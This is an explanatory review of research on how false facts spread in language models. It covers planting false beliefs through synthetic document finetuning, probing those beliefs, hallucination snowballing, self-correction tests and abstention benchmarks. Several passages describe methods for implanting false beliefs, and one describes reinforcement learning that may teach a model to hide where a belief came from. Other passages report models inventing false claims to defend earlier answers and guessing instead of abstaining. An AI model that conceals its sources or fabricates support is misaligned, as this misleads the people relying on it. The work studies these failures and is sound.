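The team wanted to measure *belief depth*, meaning how much a planted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. This covers whether the model uses the fact widely, whether it defends the fact when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally like things it learned normally. "Belief" here is shorthand for these measurable properties.

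#### The cake at 450°F

One of the planted facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). The team tested its reach in three ways:

- **Downstream tasks.** The model had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe.
- **Causal implications.** The model answered questions about a direct consequence, such as heat-safety rules in a commercial bakery, without any mention of cake temperatures.
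- **Fermi estimates.** The model made a rough calculation that depended on the fact through several steps. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

The oven task is the closest to an agent's work. A program that sets the oven to 450°F by default runs without errors and passes any test that doesn't check the temperature, so the mistake would go unnoticed until a cake burned.

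Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the team left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. The rates are therefore shares of the clear answers, and they somewhat overstate how well the method worked if many answers were vague.

After synthetic document finetuning, Llama consistently used the false facts in downstream tasks, except for the egregious ones, including the one about the cake. The effects also reached well beyond the original subject, as when a false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. The documents were all in English, but the model's answers matched the false facts equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

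Prompting also worked well on these tests, but AlphaEdit mostly failed. All three methods were tested on the same facts and questions, so easier tests alone can't explain the contrast with the earlier editing results.

In the published transcripts, one planted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, supposedly a discovery made by a Dr Elena Marconi in 2018. When the fine-tuned model had to improve a failing trading algorithm, it built its plan around the discovery, cited Marconi's research as the foundation, and wrote code to train a model of the effect. The AlphaEdit version also mentioned Fibonacci levels, because real traders use them, but not the invented discovery.

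In another task, the models estimated how much tuition certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance bring in. The fine-tuned model listed the false discovery among the reasons for growing demand and estimated $66 million. The AlphaEdit version estimated $23.4 million. We can't tell from one pair of answers how much of the difference came from the false fact. But someone who saw only the $66 million couldn't tell that the reasoning behind it included an invented discovery.

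#### Which documents work

The team varied the documents to find out what makes a belief spread.

A model trained on rewordings of the original description instead of varied documents answered direct questions about as well, but was much less likely to apply the fact elsewhere. This fits the results of narrow editing, where models also recalled facts without reliably using them.

The false beliefs typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to appear, and the egregious ones needed the most. In one run, the team kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. Belief in an egregious false claim about a common programming practice fell from 80% to 50%.

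Making the sources seem less credible, by replacing famous institutions with unknown or fictional ones, hardly changed the results. More surprisingly, a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to instil something false also made little difference, except with the egregious facts. Llama could easily recognise the warning when asked whether the document was trustworthy, but it still learned the content during training.

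### Do planted facts survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues told the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a passage containing the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Facts planted by synthetic document finetuning mostly survived these challenges, though egregious ones held up less well. Facts given by prompting often did not survive.

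One example is the Kansas amendment, which voters rejected. In the debate, the fine-tuned model defended the false claim that it had passed, using details from the planted story such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model also defended the claim at first, but eventually conceded that its account didn't make sense.

With the egregious false facts, the answer often depended on the context of the question. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse-cube law in physics problems, but correctly identified that law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The true law was evidently still stored in the model, but ordinary physics problems didn't elicit it.

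#### Longer thinking

The team tested whether longer reasoning would help Qwen3-32B find the contradiction, using six of the facts, two from each class except the after-cutoff one. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, for example by asking for more steps or forcing an exact number of tokens, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. None of the four methods consistently reduced its belief in the false facts.

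In one trace about the cake, Qwen wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Across the experiments, once the model had taken a position early in its chain of thought, it switched in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth if the false fact was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible.

The models that returned to the old fact while thinking had a photo to go by, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this one. Qwen could only check the false fact against other things in its weights, and the training had changed many of those as well. The team also stopped at 1,200 tokens because Qwen began to repeat itself. That is short for a reasoning model today, and a model better trained to question its own assumptions might benefit more from thinking longer.

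#### Reading the model's internal state

The third part of belief depth relies on *truth probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 ordinary statements, then applied it to the planted facts. After either prompting or synthetic document finetuning, the probe tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false, again except for the most egregious facts.

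They then tried a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and added 20 facts they had not planted to the test. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a new probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts. For these, the team found no simple signal that distinguished the false beliefs from genuine knowledge.

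Even where a probe succeeds, the model may still believe the fact. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than normal web text does, and the probe may have partly detected that difference.

A false fact's plausibility beforehand was a good predictor of how successfully it could be planted. The team measured plausibility by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a two-way choice, and this measure explained close to 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Across models from 1 to 72 billion weights, planted facts were at least as firmly established in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

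### False facts in the prompt

Results from prompting had already hinted that a model can use a false fact without holding on to it very firmly. To study this more closely, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in a marked slot in the prompt before each document. They wanted a single model that would accept any new fact placed in that slot.

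An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and didn't name the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original model scored 9%. The score rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

The original model, which scored low, often went along with the false fact, but when it did, it almost always said where the fact came from. This lets a reader see the premise and judge its source, whereas a fact recalled from the weights comes without a stated source.

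One transcript has the same structure as the Kathmandu booking. The prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The trained model wrote that it remembered this date, then subtracted 1995 from 2023 and got 28. It then tried to confirm the year but only restated it.

On most classes of fact, the model used its new beliefs in causal questions and Fermi estimates almost as often as models taught a single fact through synthetic document finetuning used theirs. But it dropped the fact more often than those models did when a user objected twice that reliable sources disagreed.

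The researchers also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt, which made it hold on to its facts more often. They warn that this may have taught it to hide the source without changing what it believed, since the reward was close to their measure of belief. The results may also not carry over to larger models. Qwen3.6-27B learned to act on about 90% of the facts, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%.

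How well a false belief withstands challenge may matter less for silent errors than for debates. When an agent sets up an oven or books a meeting, usually nobody disputes its facts, so a false belief it would abandon after two objections can still determine the result.

### What decides whether a false fact spreads

These findings are consistent with each other if how far a false fact spreads depends on both how strongly the model's other knowledge contradicts it and how much varied training supports it.

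A ROME edit changes one association and leaves everything else the model learned about the subject unchanged. Any reasoning that bypasses the edited layers still leads to the old fact. Training on forty thousand documents changes much more, because the documents also cover the reasons for the false fact, its consequences and the people involved. If the model then checks the false fact against related information it has learned, that information is likely to support it.

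The best evidence that training matters is that AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning had such different effects with the same 24 facts. The best evidence that plausibility also matters is that synthetic document finetuning worked much less well on the egregious ones. Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that plausibility matters. After plain fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B got 53% of the multi-hop questions right on MQuAKE's random counterfactual changes and 91% on its set of changes over time. The two sets differ in other ways, so plausibility probably explains only part of that gap.

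Gao and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on a plausible fact may take far fewer than 40,000 documents. Fine-tuning on reworded questions and answers was enough for Qwen3-32B to use a new chief executive or head of government in 87% of multi-hop questions. Larger and more varied training may be needed mainly for facts that are hard to train into a model, or for beliefs that must hold up when challenged.

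Synthetic document finetuning also has side effects that could exaggerate the spread. Even with ordinary web pages mixed in, the fine-tuned models mentioned the planted topics somewhat more often than the original did. Sutradhar and Roger found that such models also got worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. What looks like deep belief in one false fact could partly be a general tendency to accept false claims.

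### Which case do natural errors resemble?

Outdated facts are probably the closest to the planted ones. They used to be true, so they have all the support that a true fact has. A model that still stores last year's prime minister as the current one will also store that person's spouse, party and policies, all consistent with one another. We should expect this kind of error to spread easily and lead to conclusions that look consistent. The same goes for an old version of a software tool, whose commands, settings and examples all match.

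Popular misconceptions are also plausible and supported by many documents. The main difference is that ordinary training text usually contains corrections too. Slocum's team tested warnings, but on documents that then asserted the false claim at length, unlike a page that explains why the claim is wrong.

The effect of errors about **rare facts** is harder to predict. The false claim that Kathmandu is at UTC+5:30 doesn't appear across a large collection of documents, so it lacks the support that a planted fact has. But editing experiments start with a fact that the model knows, and that old fact can still interfere with the new one. A model that never learned Kathmandu's offset properly may have no correct value to return to. Experiments with narrow edits could therefore understate how far such errors spread.

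A guess, however, may change with the wording of the question. The model might use 5:30 for one booking and 5:45 for the next, in which case the error would affect only some conclusions. And if the model has encoded the right offset but failed to recall it, as in many of Calderon and colleagues' cases, it might still recall the offset while reasoning.

Many errors also don't need to spread far to do harm. The failure of narrow edits on multi-hop questions is therefore little reassurance in a case that depends on one fact, like the Kathmandu booking. The scores on reworded questions are more relevant, and on those even the narrowly edited models gave the edited answer 38–63% of the time.

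In all of the editing and finetuning experiments above, researchers planted the errors. A test on errors that models already have is still missing. Researchers could collect facts that a model reliably gets wrong and work out which conclusions follow from the false value and which from the true one. They could then ask the model for those conclusions in fresh conversations and count how often its answers match each value, separately for outdated facts, rare facts and popular misconceptions.

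There is a similar gap for agents. *Believe It or Not* gave descriptions of tools with its downstream tasks, but its published examples are single written answers that nobody carried out. An agent that had to do the job might discover the mistake, or might base several more steps on it.

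## Does a model repair a false statement it has already written?

Suppose an agent wrongly writes "Kathmandu is UTC+5:30" early in a booking task. The booking goes wrong only if the error is not corrected, so every later step is a chance for *self-correction*, which means noticing and fixing an error in its own work without outside help. An early and much-cited experiment found that models often invented further false claims to support the first one instead.

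### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- **Primes.** Is a certain number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? (The right answer was always yes.)
- **Senators.** Was there ever a US senator who represented a certain state and attended a certain college? (Always no.)
- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a route from one city to another? (Always no.)

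Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and gave an explanation afterwards. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%, and the explanations for the wrong answers contained false claims that supported those answers. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but that product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

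The team ran the same check on the other false claims. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 identified 87%. The ICML conference version (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) adds LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94%. The right answer to these questions was always no, so a general tendency to answer no could explain part of the scores.

The senator questions show the same thing with stored facts. GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about Hale separately, it gave the right college, Bowdoin. Its weights held the true fact, but it produced a false one to match the "Yes" it had already written.

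Zhang and colleagues explain this by the limited computation a transformer can do before each word. Checking whether a large number is prime, or tracing a route, takes more sequential steps than that limit allows, so the opening "Yes" or "No" is partly a guess, and the rest of the answer stays consistent with it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures, the reasoning contained a false claim of this kind.

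Reasoning models work step by step without being told to, so they rarely start with a guessed answer and then have to justify it. They can still commit early to a false premise, as Qwen3-32B did with its planted beliefs.

Snowballing also persists in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it in open models. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, made false claims 1.08 times as often right after a false claim as right after a true one. For the model with 8 billion weights, the ratio was 1.71. The effect remained in answers that mixed true and false claims, so hard topics alone don't explain it.

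The title makes this sound worse than it is. Over the same range of sizes, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% for the smallest model to 29% for the larger one. Multiplying these figures by the ratios puts the chance of a false claim after another false one at about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the larger one. The larger model made false claims less often in both cases, but its advantage was smaller after a false claim.

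### What reasoning models learned

Part of the improvement since 2023 probably comes from training data. Models trained on polished answers get almost no examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in public training sets. The typical answer in five ordinary sets of example answers had none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. The difference is large even considering that reasoning traces are much longer.

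Reasoning models are also much better than non-reasoning models at finding errors when asked to. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave models chains of reasoning and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4 found it in 44% of the arithmetic problems and 17% of the bracket-matching problems, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 91% and 89%. However, these models were told to look for a mistake, and an agent halfway through a booking usually has no such instruction.

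### The continuation test

A *continuation test* measures what a model does with an error when nobody has asked it to look for one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran it like this:

1. Have the model answer a question step by step, and keep only the cases with a correct answer and at least three steps.
2. Alter one step so that it is wrong.
3. Delete everything after that step.
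4. Make the model carry on from there, as if it had written the altered step itself.
5. Compare the new answer with the original.

Asking for the answer in a new message would be easier, but it would let the model start again from the question.

In one example, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but in the altered step she buys 7, for a total of 12. The model can *ignore* the error and conclude that she has 8 apples, *correct* it openly ("Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7"), or *follow* it and answer 12.

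Jia and Mu used three standard test sets: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles). Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. This is how often each model followed the error to a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
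| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu attribute the differences to how hard each task is for the model. Without any alterations, Gemma got 86.5% of the GSM8K questions right, 74.8% of MMLU and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard, so it followed errors more often where it was weaker. The same happened within MMLU, where the format doesn't change. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it scored 93%, and 53.7% in "global facts", although the second figure comes from only 54 continuations.

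A plausible reason is that a model needs its written steps to answer a hard question but has other ways to reach the answer to an easy one.

Overall, the kind of alteration mattered much less than difficulty. In a statistical fit, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the fit could explain, while whether the alteration changed numbers or text accounted for 0.8%. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the fit measured difficulty by sorting the questions into four groups, mostly by test set, so any other difference between the sets also counts as difficulty. The comparison within MMLU is less affected by this problem.

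The model also followed errors more often when they came early in the chain. It followed 33.5% of those inserted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those inserted three quarters of the way through.

#### How reliable the labels are

A language model labelled many of the continuations as following, ignoring or correcting the error, and two people independently labelled 500 of them as a check. The human labels agreed with the published ones 96% of the time on whether a continuation followed the error, but much less often on whether it ignored or corrected it. Of the 119 continuations in this sample with a published label of "correcting", the annotators judged that 86 just ignored the error. The published rates of open correction, such as 36.3% for Gemma on MMLU, are therefore probably far too high.

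The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high as well. In a small random sample, the annotators put the share of followed errors at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The 24% share was still higher than on the other two sets.

If a model ignores a false statement it has written, the statement stays in the chain of thought, and anyone who reads the chain will find an error that did not affect the answer.

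### The same error in someone else's message

A model that leaves an error alone may not know any better, or it may know better and fail to act. Tsui separated these by putting the same wrong answer in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error. In the other, it stood at the start of the model's own response, and the model had to continue. Here are the average shares of right answers for 14 open models without reasoning training, including a version with the word "Wait" added after the model's error:

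| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | The same, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (1 + 1 = 3) | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths with an inserted error | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths with a real wrong solution | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui calls the shortfall a *blind spot* and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

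where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy with the error in the model's response and $A_{\text{user}}$ the accuracy with it in the user's message. The average was 64.5%. A model that can tell a user that 1 + 1 isn't 3 evidently has the knowledge to correct itself, and one added word was often enough to make it do so.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they fixed errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in other text. Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, which cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those traces weren't about maths, but the model improved on maths problems. This suggests the training taught a general habit of rechecking.

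### How well reasoning models recover

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on a tougher range of disruptions. They altered the models' own chains of thought at five points, such as by inserting random characters, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. One invented fact was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives the same result as putting a 5 in front of it and subtracting 10. The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. Results were worse for smaller models and earlier disruptions.

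Recovery lengthened the reasoning, which more than tripled after some disruptions. It also seemed to depend on phrases of doubt such as "let me check". When another model rewrote the reasoning to remove those phrases but keep the content, accuracy fell, although the rewriting introduced no errors.

The scores were near-perfect partly because the team kept only questions that all nine models had originally answered correctly. The invented facts were also rather odd. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more believable mistakes and got much worse results. They took a correct explanation that the model had written, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model then had to continue from this text as if it were its own first step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 94.8% right with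 the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one, while Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

A second test used 53 wrong first steps that a 7-billion-weight reasoning model had written on competition maths problems, and from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-weight one could recover. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when continuing from these steps than when starting from the question alone, a difference of about two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored no lower.

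Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models and also found that inserted maths errors did considerably less damage to larger ones. The errors cut small models' accuracy by 50–60%.

#### Silent recovery

A reasoning model can also fix an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of four open models' reasoning. In one case, the error led to a conclusion of $20 in the reasoning, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

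The three DeepSeek-R1 models tested often reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. On school maths problems, they did this in 55–78% of the cases and openly corrected themselves in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly much more often.

The team checked two other explanations for silent recovery. Memorised answers can't explain all of it, because it also occurred on newly written questions. The models also weren't simply solving the problem again from the question, because they still recovered when the team hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning.

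The team then compared the models' internal states in these cases with their states in ordinary runs. Adding the average difference to a model's states improved its error detection, and subtracting the difference worsened it. Error detection therefore seems to be a real process inside the model, even when the text shows no trace of it.

#### The missing tests on frontier models

The newest closed model in these experiments is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, which had a blind spot of 41% in Tsui's tests. Outsiders mostly can't run a continuation test on the leading models because the companies' interfaces don't let a user write the beginning of a response for the model to continue. Liao and colleagues had the same problem with the hidden reasoning of closed models. The trends with size and reasoning training suggest that the leading models of late 2026 recover from inserted errors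 considerably better than the models tested here, but this is an extrapolation that the developers could easily test.

### Inserted errors are not the model's own

Nearly all of these results depend on errors that researchers inserted. A model would probably never have written "3 + 4 = 6" by itself, so the line may be unlikely enough in context for the model to react to it. A model's own errors are, almost by definition, text to which it assigned a high probability.

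The clearest warning against generalising from inserted errors comes from Phan and colleagues, who also examined the same models' unaltered reasoning. The 8-billion-weight R1 model reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the school maths questions. On 1.9% of all the questions, it reached a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer, so it silently recovered from about one in nine of its own wrong conclusions. For the other models, and on harder problems, the rate was between zero and one in eleven. These rates are based on very few questions and don't count errors that the models fixed before they finished reasoning. Even so, they are far below the 55–78% for inserted errors.

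Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, collected 2,017 reasoning errors that four open models made on their own in maths problems. The models have 7 to 15 billion weights and do not use long reasoning, and each was given problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They still reached the right answer after 231 of the errors (11%), with rates ranging from 7% for Qwen2.5 7B to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B.

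The made-up calculation of silent contamination at the beginning assumed that an agent fails to repair 90% of the false facts it relies on. Theron's figures are close to that but only cover maths, and a strong reasoning model would likely do better.

#### Why training on fake errors failed

If models rarely see mistakes being fixed, training them on examples might help. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They inserted a wrong step into correct solutions, followed it with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step, and trained the models to produce the admission and the right step.

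The models learned to catch inserted errors but mostly not real ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the real errors, which were made by a model trained without inserted ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the real ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again.

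The fake errors themselves were realistic. For multiplication, the team's error generator could reproduce at least 95% of a sample of real errors digit for digit. But it couldn't reproduce their context, because it didn't place them where the model tends to go wrong. A carry error looks normal to the model at a point where it often slips, but out of place at a random point.

Jia and Mu's results also suggest that making an inserted error subtle isn't enough to make it realistic. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed the error 68% of the time when they changed a number by 1, and 65% of the time when they more than doubled it.

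This casts some doubt on the success of Tsui's fine-tuning, since the tests that showed a 76% smaller blind spot also used inserted errors. For models' own errors, Tsui could only measure how many a model caught when it saw them again in a user's message, which was between 4.3% and 10.8%. Moving the error to a user's message, which had helped so much with inserted errors, did little for errors the model had made itself.

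#### Doubt in the wrong place

Theron found that the four models' stated confidence averaged above 95% at the wrong step. When Theron overwrote the stated confidence with 10%, the models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than with a stated 95%. So the models could act on doubt, but they didn't express it at the wrong step on their own.

Making a model doubt everything isn't a solution, because the same change at a correct step cut the share of solved problems by up to 22.8 percentage points. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, also found harm from misplaced doubt. In 69.6% of the cases where self-review turned a right answer into a wrong one, the cause was that the model saw a fault that wasn't there.

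### Recomputing and recalling again

Wrongly recalled facts may be the hardest errors to repair. A model can check "09:00 − 5:30 = 03:30" by redoing the subtraction from the numbers on the page. To check the 5:30 itself, it can only recall the offset again from the same weights, which may well give 5:30 again.

A few results suggest that models correct faulty reasoning more readily than false facts. The correction system in *CyberCorrect* (2026) fixed 78.3% of arithmetic errors, 65.0% of gaps in logic and 54.2% of wrong premises, though the paper counts any founding assumption as a premise, including a misread question. *MatSciBench* notes that checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly the same knowledge as finding it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) recommends that models correct faulty reasoning internally but check facts against outside evidence.

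Calculations are harder to repair than the other half of the argument implies, because a model recomputes with the same weights that got the sum wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged wrong arithmetic steps for the model to recompute, and the best prompt fixed only 11.8% of them. Gemma also followed most of the numerical errors in multistep arithmetic, even though the question contained all the numbers it needed.

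The continuation tests also show no consistent difference between factual alterations and other kinds. On MMLU, Gemma followed an alteration least often when it contradicted a factual premise, at 8.5%, compared with 31.0% for a confident assertion of a wrong answer. On GSM8K, however, contradicting a premise was among the most effective alterations. Rates also didn't consistently track how much a subject relies on recall. High-school geography, which is mostly recall, had one of the lowest rates at 9.8%, while college mathematics had one of the highest at 52.2%, close to the rate for "global facts".

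Tsui's test on models' own errors doesn't support the idea. When Llama 3.1 8B saw its errors again, it caught 10.8% of the factual ones and 4.3% of the maths ones. The test had fewer than 140 errors of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

But the low rate for contradicted premises isn't conclusive, because Jia and Mu altered only chains that had led to a correct answer. In most of those cases, Gemma presumably had the true fact in its weights and could still use it. An agent with a corrupted fact may not have the true version stored anywhere.

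How repairable a recall error is therefore depends on what else the weights contain. Suppose a model gives the same wrong value with probability $p$ each time it recalls a fact afresh. The chance that at least one of $k$ further attempts gives a different value is

$$1 - p^k$$

If $p$ is 0.6, three more attempts will expose a disagreement 78% of the time, compared with only 6% if $p$ is 0.98. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. That is roughly true of separate conversations, but not of a second try a few lines below the first, because snowballing makes the model more likely to repeat what it has already written. A disagreement doesn't show which value is right.

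The model can also check a fact against related facts. If it recalls that India is at UTC+5:30 and that Nepal is 15 minutes ahead of India, it could work out that Nepal is at UTC+5:45, which contradicts the 5:30 it wrote. This could work for an isolated error about a rare fact, especially if the right value is in the weights and the model merely failed to retrieve it, as with John P. Hale's college.

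It should work much less well for facts that are out of date or deliberately planted, like Qwen3-32B's false beliefs, because the related facts a model has learned tend to be consistent with them.

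## Does a model say when it is unsure of a fact?

A model that fails to repair a false fact can still warn the reader about it. If the agent had written "I think Kathmandu is UTC+5:30, but please check", the manager could have looked up the offset in a few seconds. *Abstention* includes both warnings like this and refusals to answer. How much it helps depends on how often models recall facts wrongly and how often they abstain when that happens.

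### How often current models are wrong from memory

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual recall. An automated system used authoritative sources to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on "super.prop". Models get no search engine or other tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

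Another model then sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). Three scores follow:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

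The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, and the other numbers follow from these two:

- It answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly.
- It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 9%.
- Its hallucination rate was therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%.

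When Fable 5.2 didn't give the right answer, it probably gave a wrong one more often than it declined to answer. The share of wrong answers in these cases could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, because the published scores are rounded.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. They must have abstained far more often than Fable. Neither is among the top three on the index, so each scored at most 64, which with a 4% hallucination rate means an accuracy of at most about 66%. Each therefore abstained or gave a partly correct answer on at least a third of the questions, compared with 9% for Fable, and gave wrong answers to at most 4%, compared with 12% for Fable.

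LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers, so it can only score this well by declining to answer nearly every question.

### Why the most accurate model can look bad at admitting ignorance

Knowing many facts and recognising which ones you don't know are different abilities, and the scores from November 2025 show how much they can differ. I calculated the "wrong" columns from the published scores.

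| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy among the models tested in 2025, but it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Haiku was much less accurate and abstained far more often.

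The last column counts only answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong, and is the most useful for someone who already has an answer. Haiku has a low hallucination rate, but more than half of its answers counted here were wrong, compared with 13% of Fable's.

Fable's hallucination rate also doesn't prove that it misjudges its own knowledge. A model that answers 91 questions out of 100, each with an 87% chance of being right, will get about 79 right and 12 wrong. If it abstains on the other nine, its hallucination rate is 57%, the same as Fable's, even if it judged its chances perfectly. The rate is calculated only from the questions a model didn't get right, so it includes reasonable answers that turned out wrong but leaves out those that turned out right.

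The share of wrong answers fell from 31% with Claude 4.1 Opus to 12% with Fable 5.2, even though the newer version of the test is harder. The hallucination rate didn't fall, so most of the improvement seems to have come from recalling more facts correctly, and little from abstaining more often when the model couldn't recall a fact.

As an estimate of the probability of wrong recall, $P(W)$, 12% is surely too high for everyday facts, since the questions are meant to be ones that only an expert could answer. But the prompt also encourages abstention, and an agent in the middle of a booking rarely gets such a prompt. The hallucination rate also somewhat overstates how often errors are silent, because a wrong answer with a caveat still counts as wrong.

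### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises its expected score.

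If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the expected score for answering becomes

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

AA-Omniscience sets $\lambda$, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The best value depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a 50% threshold might be fine for a pub quiz but too low for a drug dose.

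Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't be enough, and that the main scoreboards have to stop rewarding guesses. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 on the index. In the 2025 scores, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested did better than that.

Some direct evidence suggests that rewarding right answers discourages abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on human preferences mostly made the models better at abstaining. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made them worse. The incentive account predicts this result, though the stages also differed in their training material.

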